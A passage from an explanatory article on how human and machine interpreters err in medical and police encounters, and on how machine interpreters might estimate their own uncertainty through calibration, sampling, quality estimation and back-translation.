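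The interpreter asked these questions to get information the doctor would probably want next, not because he had misheard a word. Bolden shows that they match the topics doctors raise when they diagnose chest pain. He may well have saved the doctor time, but he turned an answer about the patient's life into a frequency the patient had not given. A few turns later, the patient said he had no physical work and had tried to exercise. The interpreter kept steering him back to whether exertion brought on the pain, and reported only that the pain was sometimes related to stress and sometimes to exertion.

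The interpreter's questions were very specific, which is normally helpful. When a dose is unclear, an interpreter can offer possible readings because the doctor knows which one is right. But when an interpreter asks a patient to choose between two frequencies for a pain that follows no schedule, the choice pushes the patient towards an answer that doesn't fit. An interpreter should offer alternatives to settle what somebody said, and leave it to the doctor to narrow down what the patient has not yet said.

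In the other consultation, the doctor asks whether the patient, a woman of about 70, knows what nitroglycerin is. The interpreter begins to translate the question, stops, tells the doctor, "Yeah I'm sure she does," and then asks the patient whether she takes it. He had probably guessed the purpose of the question correctly, but the doctor received the interpreter's opinion instead of the patient's answer.

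The patients could not easily notice any of this. They could hear that the doctor had not spoken between one Russian question and the next, but they could not tell whether a follow-up was part of what he had originally asked. The doctor heard a conversation in Russian and then a short summary in English. A question that the interpreter asks on its own can easily pass for the doctor's.

Some unannounced questions do no harm. Baraldi and Gavioli's *On the achievement of question-answer sequences in interpreter-mediated interactions in healthcare* draws on about 200 consultations in Italy, where hospitals often use "intercultural mediators" instead of professional interpreters. In one, a doctor suspects that a patient who has lost a lot of weight isn't eating enough, and wants to know whether she lives alone. The mediator asks whether she has a brother. The patient says she does, which leaves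 the doctor's question unanswered, so the mediator asks, "Do you live with your brother?" The patient answers "Mh," and the mediator tells the doctor in Italian, "Yes she lives with her brother."

Baraldi and Gavioli reasonably regard the mediator's follow-up as useful, since it stayed within the doctor's question and without it the doctor would have learned only that a brother existed. The rendition was weaker because it left out the hesitation that Baraldi and Gavioli describe in the patient's "Mh". The doctor heard a plain yes, replied "very good" and moved on. If the mediator had mentioned the hesitation, the doctor could have asked whether the brother was ever home for meals.

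## How much goes wrong unnoticed when a machine interprets?

The Italian doctor who heard "yes" could not know that the patient had hesitated. People can repair only the problems they notice, so the case for letting a machine interrupt depends partly on how many problems they miss. Counting the missed problems requires reviewing the conversation afterwards with a reliable translation of both sides.

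In *Corpus of Cross-lingual Dialogues with Minutes and Detection of Misunderstandings*, Čechovič, Komorníková and colleagues (2025) studied misunderstandings in video calls between people who each spoke their own language. They named the corpus InCroMin. A speech model, Whisper, turned what each person said into English text, and a translation model, NLLB, translated the English into the other person's language. The other person received the translation only as captions. A sentence going from Czech to Russian was therefore translated twice, and either translation could introduce an error.

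The researchers recruited volunteers, mostly people they knew, and asked them to talk for half an hour about something they had in common, such as a student's project. Many of the volunteers could have spoken English to each other but agreed not to. In two of the meetings, staff from an integration centre acted out an interview between a refugee and an official. The first release contains ten meetings, with 24 participants, 12 languages and about five hours of audio, 45 percent of it in Czech.

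Two annotators then read corrected English translations of 14 two-person meetings, some of them from a planned second release, and marked the misunderstandings. They counted a misunderstanding as noticed if the speakers soon reacted to it, for example by repeating something or asking for clarification. The speakers gave no sign of noticing 43 percent of the 222 misunderstandings.

Translation errors, including misheard words, caused 36.5 percent of the misunderstandings. Another 29.7 percent could have happened in a shared language, such as when one person mentioned something the other did not know about. Technical faults such as a bad connection caused 19.4 percent. Delay caused the remaining 14.4 percent, because people sometimes replied to the last caption after the other person had moved on. Even perfect translation would have left most of these misunderstandings. Čechovič and colleagues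 do not report how many misunderstandings of each kind went unnoticed, so the share for translation errors alone could be higher or lower than 43 percent.

The total of 222 probably counts many misunderstandings twice, because the researchers added up everything each annotator marked, and both annotators covered 11 of the meetings. Only one covered the other three. On average, an annotator found about nine misunderstandings in a meeting, roughly four of them unnoticed. In a half-hour conversation, that is one unnoticed misunderstanding about every eight minutes.

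The annotators broadly agreed on which meetings had many unnoticed misunderstandings. Their counts had a correlation of 0.90, but the researchers always put the lower count of each pair first, which inflates the correlation. The researchers did not check whether the two annotators had marked the same passages.

The unnoticed share was 36 percent in the nine meetings with a Czech speaker and 53 percent in the five without one. The researchers suggest the share was lower in the Czech meetings because many of them were between a professor and his students, who already knew what the others were likely to say. A doctor and a new patient are less able to predict what the other will say, so 53 percent may be the better guide for a clinic, but it comes from only five meetings.

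The true share could be even higher. The annotators worked from corrected translations, which show what each speaker said, not what the other person read on the screen. If a caption gave the wrong date and the reader answered "fine", the corrected translation would look like a successful exchange.

### When the attempt at repair goes wrong too

The participants also gave 45 questionnaire answers. About 16 percent rated the system as usable already, 36 percent as usable but tedious, and 44 percent as usable if certain faults were fixed. Only two people would rather have avoided the meeting. Most thought the conversation went more slowly than normal, typically at about half speed, though many put it at 70 to 80 percent of normal speed. These are impressions, since nobody held the same meetings in a shared language for comparison.

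Some users complained that the system mistranslated talk about the conversation itself, such as questions about who should speak first, and the wrong version could look like a new topic. It also turned some questions into statements and some statements into questions. Some users reported that it produced short affirmative sentences in response to any sound.

People use this kind of talk to repair misunderstandings. If a patient asks "Fifteen?" and the doctor's screen shows "Fifteen.", the doctor sees a confirmation when the patient was asking for one. If the machine translates a cough as "Yes", the doctor sees an answer that nobody gave. A question from the machine has an advantage because the machine can ask it directly in the doctor's language, without having to recognise or translate it first, but the machine still has to understand the answer.

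### Can a language model find the misunderstandings?

Čechovič and colleagues also gave the meeting transcripts to Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google language model, and asked it to point out misunderstandings. The annotators, who had already made their own lists, then judged the model's suggestions. They agreed with the model on 122 misunderstandings, found another 137 that it had missed, and rejected 36 that only the model had reported.

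Two standard measures describe such a result. Precision is the share of the model's reports that were right, and recall is the share of the real misunderstandings that it found:

- Precision = 122 / (122 + 36) = 77 percent
- Recall = 122 / (122 + 137) = 47 percent

Čechovič and colleagues report a precision of 47 percent and a recall of 77 percent, but their own counts give the reverse. The published figures describe a detector that catches most misunderstandings, but about half of its alarms are false. According to the counts, the model was usually right when it reported a problem but missed more than half of the problems. A machine interpreter with that detector would seldom interrupt needlessly, but it would often fail to flag a misunderstanding.

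Neither figure is very firm. The 122 and 137 add up to 259, which is more than the 222 misunderstandings in the main count. The annotators may have accepted some misunderstandings that the model suggested and they had missed. They also disagreed about what was a false alarm. In each of five meetings, one annotator rejected four of the model's suggestions and the other rejected none. The model also often reported a single misunderstanding in a long stretch of talk where the annotators had marked several, which lowers its recall.

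Gemini 1.5 Pro is also several generations old, and a current model might do much better. But Gemini 1.5 Pro had the transcript of the whole meeting, whereas a machine interpreter in a live conversation has only what people have said so far. The strange reply that reveals a misunderstanding may not come for another minute. The interpreter does have its own confidence scores as evidence, which a transcript lacks.

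### Errors in clinics

A misunderstanding about a student project costs a few minutes. Several recent studies have looked at medical conversations, where it can cost more.

*Using artificial intelligence based language interpretation in non-urgent paediatric emergency consultations* (Brandenberger, Stedman and colleagues, 2025) tested Google Translate's conversation mode with an acted consultation about a child with a cough or cold and a fever. A clinician played the doctor in English, and a professional interpreter played the parent in Spanish, French, Urdu, Arabic or Mandarin. The app showed each speaker's words as text before reading out the translation. If the text contained a mistake, the speaker stopped and repeated the sentence, up to two times.

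The consultation had 109 paragraphs in each language. The table shows how many the app got wrong at first and what happened to them.

| Language | Wrong at first | Caught and corrected | Caught but not corrected | Not caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 26 | 19 | 3 | 4 |
| French | 15 | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| Urdu | 22 | 4 | 7 | 11 |
| Arabic | 9 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| Mandarin | 17 | 3 | 2 | 12 |
| All five | 89 | 39 | 16 | 34 |

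After corrections, the share of paragraphs that were conveyed correctly ranged from 83.5 percent in Urdu to 95.4 percent in French. Of the 89 mistakes, 34 (38 percent) were not caught. This is close to the 43 percent in InCroMin, but here "not caught" means the speaker's own text on the screen looked right, so the listener might still have questioned the translation.

The screen helped speakers notice when the app had misheard them, as when the doctor said "little one" and the app wrote "Italy won". But a speaker who sees the right words in their own language has no reason to suspect the translation. When a French-speaking parent said "il est vraiment enrhumé", meaning that the child was really congested, the app translated it as "he is really pissed off". When an Urdu-speaking parent mentioned two or three extra diapers, the parent seemed to the doctor to mean anything from one to 2,000.

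Any doctor would question a report of 2,000 diapers, but a wrong temperature is more dangerous because it can look reasonable. In Urdu, the app got the fever's temperature right only when the parent used English numbers. Showing doctors their own words would help when the machine mishears a blurred "fifteen", but not when it recognizes a number correctly and then mistranslates it.

The tests took place in early 2023, used an older version of the app, and covered one mild illness. They were also unusually careful. Each took about three hours, and both actors spoke both languages.

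Newer software has not removed the problem. In *Google Translate Voice App vs. Qualified Interpreters*, Feinberg, Lee-Laminack and colleagues (2026) compared the app with trained interpreters on 14 passages of doctors' speech from real outpatient visits, with each passage's "ah" and "um" left in. In early 2026, one of the researchers read the passages aloud to Google Translate, which translated them into six languages. The interpreters worked from the original recordings. Other translators, who had not seen the original English, translated everything back into English. An experienced clinician then judged which errors mattered medically, without knowing whether an interpreter or the app had made them.

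The clinician found a medically significant error in 28 of the app's 84 translations (33.3 percent) and in four of the interpreters' 84 (4.8 percent). The app's error rate varied widely by language. Of the 14 passages in each language, it made such an error in two in Spanish, two in Vietnamese, seven in Swahili and eight in Burmese. *Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions* (2025) reports an even wider gap between languages for AI translations of written text. In Spanish, 7 percent of sections had a clinically important error whether AI or a professional translated them. In Somali, 92 percent of the sections translated by AI had one, compared with 13 percent of those translated by professionals.

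In one of Feinberg and colleagues' examples, a doctor giving instructions about medicine said "every morning even if you don't have a headache", and the translation came back as "If you don't have a headache every morning." This sounds normal, so a patient would have no reason to ask about it. The researchers recommend teach-back, in which the doctor asks patients to explain the instructions in their own words. That could expose the error, provided the machine translated the explanation correctly.

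The test was harder than a typical exchange in one respect, because the passages averaged almost 80 words and the app had to handle each one in a single go. Some of the errors may have come from the translation back into English. For Burmese, the researchers list four passages with linguistic errors but eight with clinical ones, although the clinician was supposed to review only passages with linguistic errors. The count of four may leave out translations that were only partly wrong.

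An app built for clinics did better in Spanish. In *Evaluating LingualAI*, Singh, Jaimes Garcia and colleagues (2026) compared the app, which came from their own university, with certified interpreters in scripted ear, nose and throat visits. Nine bilingual clinicians rated the recordings on a five-point scale. For accuracy of meaning, the app averaged 4.70 and the interpreters 4.82, a difference within the margin the researchers had set in advance. The app was rated less fluent, at 3.72 against the interpreters' 4.86.

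We cannot tell from these averages how often a patient would have received a harmful sentence. A score of 4.70 could come from many trivial flaws or from a few serious mistakes. Listeners could not have relied on the app's stilted delivery as a warning either, because it often sounded unnatural when the meaning was right.

Hospitals are now trying such systems with real patients. *Monash Health trials Heidi AI translation in hospitals* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes a trial of live translation in ten languages across an Australian health network where 45 percent of patients speak a language other than English at home. *St James's Hospital seeking tech solution after hiring interpreters 9,382 times* (Echo Live, 2026) reports that a large Dublin hospital wants a system for urgent moments and short appointments.

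Asking participants whether the conversation went well will not be enough to evaluate these systems. Feinberg and colleagues cite earlier research in which health professionals said they had achieved their goal in over 80 percent of machine-translated consultations but were satisfied with the communication in only 54 percent. The review *Beyond translation* (2026) reports that patients often find even imperfect AI interpreting reassuring. A patient who is told the wrong dose in a clear voice may still be satisfied. A trial therefore has to record at least some of the conversations and have bilingual reviewers check them.

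### How often do human interpreters get it wrong?

Human interpreters also make many mistakes. Flores, Abreu and colleagues (2012), in *Errors of Medical Interpretation and Their Potential Clinical Consequences*, recorded 57 visits by Spanish-speaking families to two children's emergency departments in Massachusetts. They found 1,884 errors and judged that 18 percent could have had clinical consequences, according to KFF Health News' *Trained Interpreters For Patients With Limited English Can Help Avoid Medical Mishaps*. That is about 33 errors per visit, about six of them potentially harmful.

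Training made a large difference. The review *Professional Interpreter Services and the Impact on Hospital Care Outcomes* reports that 12 percent of errors had possible consequences with professional interpreters, compared with 22 percent with untrained ones such as relatives and 20 percent with no interpreter. Among professionals with more than 100 hours of training, the share was 2 percent.

This 12 percent is not comparable with Google Translate's 33.3 percent, because Flores and colleagues measured the share of errors that could do harm, while Feinberg and colleagues measured the share of passages that contained a harmful error. An interpreter who made hundreds of trivial errors would look very safe by Flores's measure. Feinberg's comparison is fairer because the human interpreters and the app translated the same passages, but each language had only one interpreter, so the results partly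 reflect who took part. The Amharic interpreter made three of the four serious human errors.

People also miss errors by human interpreters. Omissions made up about 42 percent of the professionals' errors in Flores's 2012 study, and an omission leaves the listener nothing to question. *The safety of health care for ethnic minority patients*, a systematic review, lists examples from a 2003 study by Flores and others. Interpreters left out questions about drug allergies and instructions on how much antibiotic to give. One told a mother to put oral amoxicillin into both of the child's ears.

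A machine interpreter can be useful even if some of its errors go unnoticed. In Spanish, it may well be safer than using a relative or having no interpreter, though none of these studies tested that directly. The case is much weaker for Burmese or Swahili.

### A question on a Kansas highway

Emerson (2026) argues in the Irish Times column *Lost in translation* that if AI translation can work in an emergency department, it can succeed in most places. But emergency staff can often check an answer by examining the patient, while a police officer who asks for permission to search a car has only the answer to rely on.

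*Memorandum and Order*, issued by the US District Court for the District of Kansas in June 2018, describes such a case. On September 21, 2017, a state trooper stopped Omar Cruz-Zamora, who spoke Spanish and very little English. The trooper typed questions into Google Translate on a laptop, and Cruz-Zamora read the Spanish on the screen and answered aloud. The trooper eventually asked to search the car, pointing to his own eyes and then to the car. He testified that Cruz-Zamora replied "yeah, yeah, go". The search turned up about 14 pounds of methamphetamine and cocaine.

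The trooper remembered typing either "Can I search the car?" or "Can I search your car?" Google Translate turned the first into "¿Puedo buscar el auto?" The verb "buscar" means to look for something, and Google Translate turned the sentence back into English as "Can I find the car?"

An interpreter who reviewed the recording counted nine times when Cruz-Zamora said he did not understand. One came just before he appeared to consent, when he said "Cómo", which is translated in the transcript as "How" but can also mean "What do you mean?" The trooper typed something more, and Cruz-Zamora answered, "Ah okay. Yeah… yeah. Go. Yes." Nobody had kept a record of what the trooper typed or what appeared on the screen, so the court could not tell which question Cruz-Zamora was answering.

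The trooper could check the translations by whether the answers fit his questions, and he testified that they seemed appropriate. People who share a language use the same check, and it usually works. It was little help here, because "yeah, go" fits "Can I find the car?" about as well as it fits "Can I search the car?"

The court excluded the drugs from evidence because the government had failed to prove clear and specific consent, though it did not find that Cruz-Zamora had certainly misunderstood. It also rejected the argument that the trooper had reasonably trusted the program. The court held that an officer might reasonably use Google Translate to ask for a name or a destination, but not to obtain consent to an otherwise illegal search, especially with more reliable options available. In a similar case in Texas, another court had accepted a search after an officer used the words "Puedo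 buscar", but that officer had first asked in English while pointing to the trunk, and the driver had opened it.

This was typed text, and the software is nine years old, so a current system may well produce a better verb. But the English word "search" still covers both looking for a car and looking through it, and a machine that detected uncertainty could have prompted the trooper to clarify which he meant before showing Cruz-Zamora a translation.

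Courts also threw out evidence from a search that followed a spoken exchange through Google Translate. *The Scariest AI Interpreting and Translation True Stories* (rpstranslations, 2026), an interpreter's blog post, describes the 2018 traffic stop in Pennsylvania, in which a trooper and a Spanish-speaking driver passed a phone back and forth and spoke into it. One of the driver's answers came out as "you already see the see a bear for the girl the suitcase", and more garbled text followed. The trooper still went on to search the luggage and the car, although he had consent forms in Spanish in his vehicle.

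## How can a machine interpreter tell that it may be wrong?

A machine interpreter has to estimate its own reliability from other evidence, because nobody in a live conversation has a correct translation to check its version against. It can use the probabilities it computed while translating, translate the same words several times and see whether the results agree, or have a second program check the translation.

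### What a confidence score should mean

A confidence score is only useful if it matches how often the system is right. This match is called calibration. Suppose a machine gives a score of 0.8 to 100 doses it interprets. If 80 are right, the scores are well calibrated. If only 60 are right, the machine is overconfident, and a clinic that trusted the scores would expect 20 wrong doses and get 40.

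Researchers often measure calibration by grouping outputs with similar scores and comparing each group's average score with the share that was right. The average of these gaps, weighted by the size of each group, is the expected calibration error. For example, a speech recogniser might give 80 words a score of 0.9 and get 85 percent of them right, a gap of 0.05. It might give another 20 words a score of 0.6 and get 40 percent right, a gap of 0.20. The expected calibration error is then:

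0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.08

To help a machine interpreter decide when to ask for clarification, its confidence scores have to be lower for wrong translations than for right ones. Even perfectly calibrated scores may not meet this requirement. If a machine translates 90 percent of sentences correctly and gives every translation a score of 0.9, its scores are accurate on average but don't help to find the wrong translations.

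### Confidence in the words it heard

A speech recogniser writes its transcript one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability and usually picks the most likely one. That token's probability is its confidence score. For the doctor's blurred dose, the recogniser might give "fifteen" 0.55 and "fifty" 0.42. These probabilities are the most useful signal for a misheard number because they show that the word is uncertain and which two numbers to ask about.

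Noise makes these scores less trustworthy. In *Identifying and Calibrating Overconfidence in Noisy Speech Recognition*, Huo, Zhang and Tang (2025) mixed 400 recorded English sentences with noise at 29 levels and transcribed them with a version of Whisper. Recognition began to fail rapidly once the noise was stronger than the speech, but the scores stayed fairly well calibrated until the noise was 5 to 10 decibels stronger. Beyond that point, many wrong words received high scores. In the noisiest part of the test, 11.1 percent of all tokens were wrong but scored above 0.7. The figure was still 5 percent when the speech was 5 to 10 decibels stronger than the noise.

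Huo and colleagues then trained a small add-on to find tokens with suspiciously high confidence scores and lower those scores. In heavy noise, it cut the expected calibration error from 0.086 to 0.036 and the share of confident mistakes from 11.1 to 6.6 percent. But it hardly improved how well the scores separated right words from wrong ones. At the cut-off where the two error rates were equal, the system would still have accepted about 28 percent of the wrong tokens and queried about 28 percent of the right ones. Even in the quietest recordings, both rates were around 25 percent. A machine that asked about every low-scoring word would therefore interrupt far too often, so it makes more sense to check the scores of doses, dates and other important words.

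Developers can also train a recogniser to judge its own transcripts. *Adopting Whisper for Confidence Estimation* (Aggarwal, Nair and colleagues, 2025) trains Whisper to take in a recording and a transcript and give each word a confidence score. The smallest version did better than a strong conventional add-on of similar size on eight data sets unlike the one used for training.

Even when these scores are accurate, they only measure whether the words were recognised correctly. A recogniser can correctly give a high score to the surgeon's words "You should be walking by Friday" without any warning that the sentence has two meanings.

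### Confidence in the words it chose

A translation model also produces its output token by token, with a probability for each token. A developer can average these probabilities to get one score for a whole sentence. *Visualizing Uncertainty in Translation Tasks* (2025) does this with both the arithmetic mean and the geometric mean. Computing these scores takes almost no extra time because the model has already computed the probabilities.

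An average probability can hide a single doubtful word. If a translation has 19 tokens with a probability of 0.95 and one with 0.5, the arithmetic mean is 0.93 and the geometric mean is 0.92. The sentence looks safe, although the doubtful token might be the dose. A medical system should therefore check the probabilities of important words separately.

Low probabilities can also be false alarms. "Every evening" can be "cada noche" or "todas las noches" in Spanish, and a model may split the probability between them because both are acceptable. Each phrase then gets a lower score even though the meaning is clear. The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) identifies this as a basic problem with token probabilities in language models.

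In a chained system, a misheard word does not lower these probabilities. The translation model can give "quince" a probability of almost 1, because that is the correct translation of "fifteen".

### Translating the same sentence several times

To separate doubt about meaning from a choice of wording, a machine can generate several translations and check whether they mean the same thing. The best-known version of this method, semantic entropy, was proposed by Kuhn and others in 2023. The system samples, say, ten translations, using some randomness so that they can differ. A second model puts two translations in the same group if each one implies the other. The system then calculates how evenly the translations are spread across the groups, where p is the share in each group:

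Entropy = −Σ p × log₂ p

If all ten translations mean "every evening" but word it differently, they form one group and the entropy is zero. If six of the translations of "You should be walking by Friday" are instructions and four are forecasts, the entropy is 0.97, close to the maximum of 1 for two groups. The machine can also use these groups to offer the surgeon the two readings.

*Evaluating Chinese Ambiguity Understanding in Large Language Models* (2026) applies this method to ambiguous Chinese sentences, to test whether a model's translations cover the different meanings. It compares the translations with a paraphrase model because having a large language model judge every pair would be too expensive. A machine interpreter has the same cost problem, and delay matters too because people are waiting. In consecutive mode, it could generate the translations in parallel, but it would still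 have to compare them before speaking.

Sampling misses any mistake that the model makes every time. If a model has learned the wrong meaning of a word, ten samples will probably all contain the same error. A different model may not make that error, so *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) adds disagreement between models to disagreement within one model. On eight question-answering tests, this raised the average score of the uncertainty measure from 0.617 to 0.718. In German-to-English translation, greater disagreement was only moderately correlated with lower quality.

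### Which doubts need the speaker?

Suppose a machine is unsure how to translate a medical term into Burmese because it learned from very little Burmese text. More data or a better model could remove this doubt. Researchers call this kind of doubt epistemic uncertainty. *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the similar example of a model trained mostly on English that has to work in a language with few resources. The doctor might help by explaining the term, but so could a medical dictionary, a stronger model or a human interpreter.

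The surgeon's sentence about Friday is different because no amount of training data would tell a model whether this surgeon meant an instruction or a forecast. Researchers classify this kind of ambiguity as aleatoric uncertainty, and *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that even a "perfect model" cannot resolve it. Sometimes a better model could work out the meaning from earlier remarks. If nothing in the context settles it and the other language forces a choice, the machine has to ask the surgeon.

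The blurred dose does not fit neatly into either category. A better microphone might have prevented the problem, and a better recogniser might find a trace of the final "n". But if the recording doesn't contain the sound, no model can recover it. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) calls the two-way division too crude for language models, though it may still be a useful starting point.

In practice, an interpreter needs to determine whether anything other than the speaker could settle the question in time. The machine can try a stronger model first. If several good models each alternate between the same two readings, the sentence itself is probably ambiguous. If each model gives a consistent reading but the models disagree, at least one probably lacks some knowledge, and the doctor may not be the right person to ask.

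### Having another model grade the translation

Developers train quality estimation models on translations that people have rated. The models receive the source and the translation and predict a rating, and some also mark the words that look wrong. They can catch an omission or a mistranslation that the interpreter produced with high confidence.

A quality estimation model that reads text cannot detect a misheard "fifteen" either, because it depends on the transcript. *Why We Need Speech to Evaluate Speech Translation* (Züfle, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested the widely used model CometKiwi with human and automatic transcripts. With automatic transcripts, the model's correlation with human ratings fell from 0.33 to 0.28 for English to German and from 0.36 to 0.29 for English to Chinese.

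Models that process the original speech could in principle avoid this problem, but so far they make poor use of the sound. Züfle and colleagues tested them on pairs of translations where only the speaker's voice showed which was right. Some pairs depended on the speaker's gender, as when a woman says "I'm tired" and Spanish needs "cansada" rather than "cansado". Others depended on stress, pauses or intonation. Existing speech-based models did no better than chance. Such a model would probably miss the error seen in the Czech video calls, where a question such as "Fifteen?" became a statement.

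The latest scores also look much better for comparing systems than for judging single sentences. For a 2026 shared task, where research groups test their models on the same data, *HydraQE* (Krahn and Fosler-Lussier, 2026) reports about 96 percent agreement with human raters on which translation systems were better. For individual segments, the correlation was only 0.29, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means perfect agreement. Ignoring ties, the model and the raters put about 65 of every 100 pairs in the same order, compared with 50 by chance. Each pair was two systems' translations of the same segment, so the test did not measure how well an interpreter could decide which of its own sentences to question.

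### Macháček's project on live translation

In 2025, Sperber and colleagues described uncertainty in speech translation as underexplored. Dominik Macháček, a researcher at Charles University in Prague, has a project on this subject. *Live Credible Translation*, Macháček's slides from May 2025, describes a plan to add quality scores to simultaneous translation and identify the cause of each error. If the sound was too noisy, the system would report that no translation was available. If an accent was difficult, it would report that it needed more time. If the translation looked wrong, it would mark the doubtful words or correct them live. An interpreter could make better use of the cause of an error than of a single score.

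The project's main publication on error detection so far is Macháček, Züfle and Klejch (2026), *Automatic Labelling of Speech Translation Errors*. Three volunteers marked the errors in machine translations of 32 minutes of speech, and the researchers tested whether existing models would mark the same words. They scored the overlap from 0 to 100, combining precision and recall. For English to Czech, the best model scored 38.7. When the Czech volunteer marked the same translations again a month later, the overlap with the first attempt was 71.9. For English to German, the figures were 30.5 and 55.5. For Hebrew, the same model marked almost nothing and scored 1.8. A patient who speaks Hebrew would therefore see almost no warnings and might assume the translation was correct.

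Macháček and colleagues conclude that models working from text and models working from sound complement each other. The text model was better at finding pure translation errors, and the sound model was better at finding errors that began with a misheard word. The reasoning makes sense, but the evidence is still thin, because the differences were only about one point and the data came from two recordings with one volunteer per language.

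Macháček's project page, *Live Credible Translation*, also lists two 2026 papers on faster and better simultaneous translation. It still gives efficient, explainable, real-time quality estimation as a next objective, so the project has produced a way to measure the problem but not yet a live warning system.

### Translating back and comparing answers

A simpler check is to translate the rendition back into the original language and compare it with what the speaker said. This would have helped the Kansas trooper, because his question about searching the car came back as "Can I find the car?" But the second translation can add an error of its own and make a good rendition look bad. It can also undo the first error and so hide it, especially if the same model translates in both directions.

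Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025), in *AskQE*, go further by asking questions about the two versions. The method was designed to help English speakers decide whether to trust a translation they can't read, and it has four steps:

1. A language model lists the facts in the English source, and a second model removes any that contradict it.
2. A language model writes questions that the source answers, usually three or four per sentence.
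3. The same model answers each question twice, once from the source and once from the back-translation.
4. The system compares the two sets of answers. If they differ, the translation may be wrong.

In the previous section's example, a doctor's instruction to take a medicine "every morning even if you don't have a headache" was back-translated as "If you don't have a headache every morning". One question might be "When should the patient take the medicine?" The answer in the source is "every morning", but the back-translation has no clear answer. The method catches the error and identifies the part of the message that the machine needs to check.

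The researchers tested AskQE on medical texts in which professional translators had marked the errors. They used its scores to accept or reject each translation, and 75.75 percent of these decisions matched the professionals' judgements. Comparing the source with the back-translation gave 68.85 percent agreement, and the quality estimation model xCOMET gave 63.77 percent. These were simulated decisions about written text, with no doctor or patient involved.

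Ki and colleagues also found that AskQE had difficulty with changes in intensity, such as "small" becoming "very small", which could matter when a patient describes pain. The average scores for perfect and critically wrong translations were close, at 0.736 and 0.688, so the method will misjudge many individual sentences. It uses a 2024 language model, and a current one would probably write and answer the questions better. It would still miss a misheard dose, though, because AskQE also starts from the transcript.

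### Asking a language model how sure it is

If the interpreter runs on a general language model, a developer can also instruct the model to estimate the probability that its translation is right. Researchers have mostly tested such estimates on exam questions, trivia and mathematics, so the results only suggest how reliable they might be for interpreting.

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. On average, the models' confidence in their answers was 88 percent, but they were right 79 percent of the time. They were underconfident on easy tests and overconfident on hard ones. In the hardest version of one task, guessing a person's age at death to within a year, their confidence was 34.2 percent when the real chance of being right was 9.6 percent. Like Whisper in heavy noise, an interpreter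 with the same tendency would be most overconfident in bad conditions, when it most needs to ask.

Newer models vary widely in how well their stated confidence predicts whether they are right. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave 200 multiple-choice questions to 15 models and used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so lower is better. A wrong answer scores 0.81 if given with 90 percent confidence and 0.09 if given with 30 percent. The best models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 0.103, and the worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367. Five of the 15 did worse than 0.1875, the score expected from guessing at random and always stating 25 percent confidence.

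ffrench-Constant and colleagues emphasise that the most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, was not the best calibrated. But its Brier score was the same as the winner's to three decimal places, so little depends on that. It matters more for interpreting that larger models scored better than smaller ones of the same generation. Live translation needs fast responses, which pushes developers towards small models.

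Some recent models are reliable when they express high confidence. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) reports a test on mathematical proofs in which the calibration error at the highest confidence level was 0.008 for GPT-5.2, 0.05 for Claude 4.5 Opus and 0.12 for Gemini 3.1. Almost all the other models were worst calibrated when they were most confident. The paper suggests that the three best-calibrated models had extra training that tied confidence to correctness. If so, developers can train models to be better calibrated.

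A model's estimates of its own success can be useful even on very hard tasks. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra predict its chances on open problems in geometry and then try to solve 87 of them. For a random pair of one solved and one unsolved problem, there was about a 71 percent chance that it had given the solved one the higher estimate. An interpreter whose estimates ranked its sentences that well could use them to decide which to check first, though it would still misrank many.

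### When the next words may settle it

In simultaneous mode, waiting can resolve a doubt, as with "I found it". Macháček's slides give another example: "Doctor met the patient", followed after a pause by "that she cured". Czech uses different words for a male and a female doctor, and the system can't tell which is right until it hears "she". It could show both forms at first, or say that the doctor might be a woman and confirm it later.

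A machine interpreter has to estimate whether it has heard enough before it asks a question or commits to a word. The system in *Learning When to Commit from Partial Speech for End-to-End Simultaneous Speech Translation* (Hoang and Axelrod, 2026) makes this decision every two seconds. It calculates a margin by subtracting the probability of stopping from the probability of the most likely next token. If the next token has a probability of 0.7 and stopping has a probability of 0.2, the margin is 0.5. The system adds the token if the margin reaches a set threshold, and otherwise waits for more speech. It cannot take back a word once it has added it.

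To train the system, the researchers had a speech model translate both complete recordings and their opening parts. They treated the opening words that the two translations shared as safe to output early. The better of two methods for training on this data cut the calibration error by 63 to 68 percent overall, and by 68 to 80 percent early in the sentence, when the system has heard the least.

This score estimates whether the model will change its translation, not whether the translation is right. If the model mistranslates a word the same way before and after hearing the rest, the training treats the mistake as safe. Hoang and Axelrod acknowledge that stable wording doesn't guarantee correctness, and they tested only recordings of people reading sentences aloud or speaking from prompts. Still, an interpreter could use such a score to postpone its questions. If it remains unsure when the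 speaker finishes, it may need to ask.

### "Intoxicado"

Every method so far works only if something looks doubtful. *Language, Interpretation, and Translation*, an article from the US National Academy of Medicine, describes a case where nothing looked doubtful. An 18-year-old of Cuban descent arrived for treatment in an abnormal mental state and complained of being "intoxicado". An untrained interpreter took this to mean "intoxicated", but in Cuban Spanish it meant that he felt nauseated. Doctors treated him for a drug overdose, but he had a ruptured brain aneurysm and was left paralysed. The malpractice lawsuit ended in a $71 million award.

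The interpreter was a person, but a machine could make the same mistake with high scores at every step. The speech recogniser would have transcribed the word correctly, and a translation model that had learned the wrong meaning would have given "intoxicated" a high probability in every sample. Translating "intoxicated" back into Spanish could easily produce "intoxicado" again, and AskQE would then find matching answers. No confidence threshold would have triggered a question. A current language model may well use the Cuban meaning, especially if it is told where the patient's family comes from, but it will get other words wrong.

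"Intoxicado" is a false friend, a word that looks like a word in another language but means something different. A machine that checked a list of known false friends would have caught it, however confident it was in its translation. Macháček's slides mention false friends as one possible resource for quality estimation. But a good model translates most of these words correctly most of the time, so a machine that stopped for every one would ask many pointless questions. It would also miss any word not on the list.

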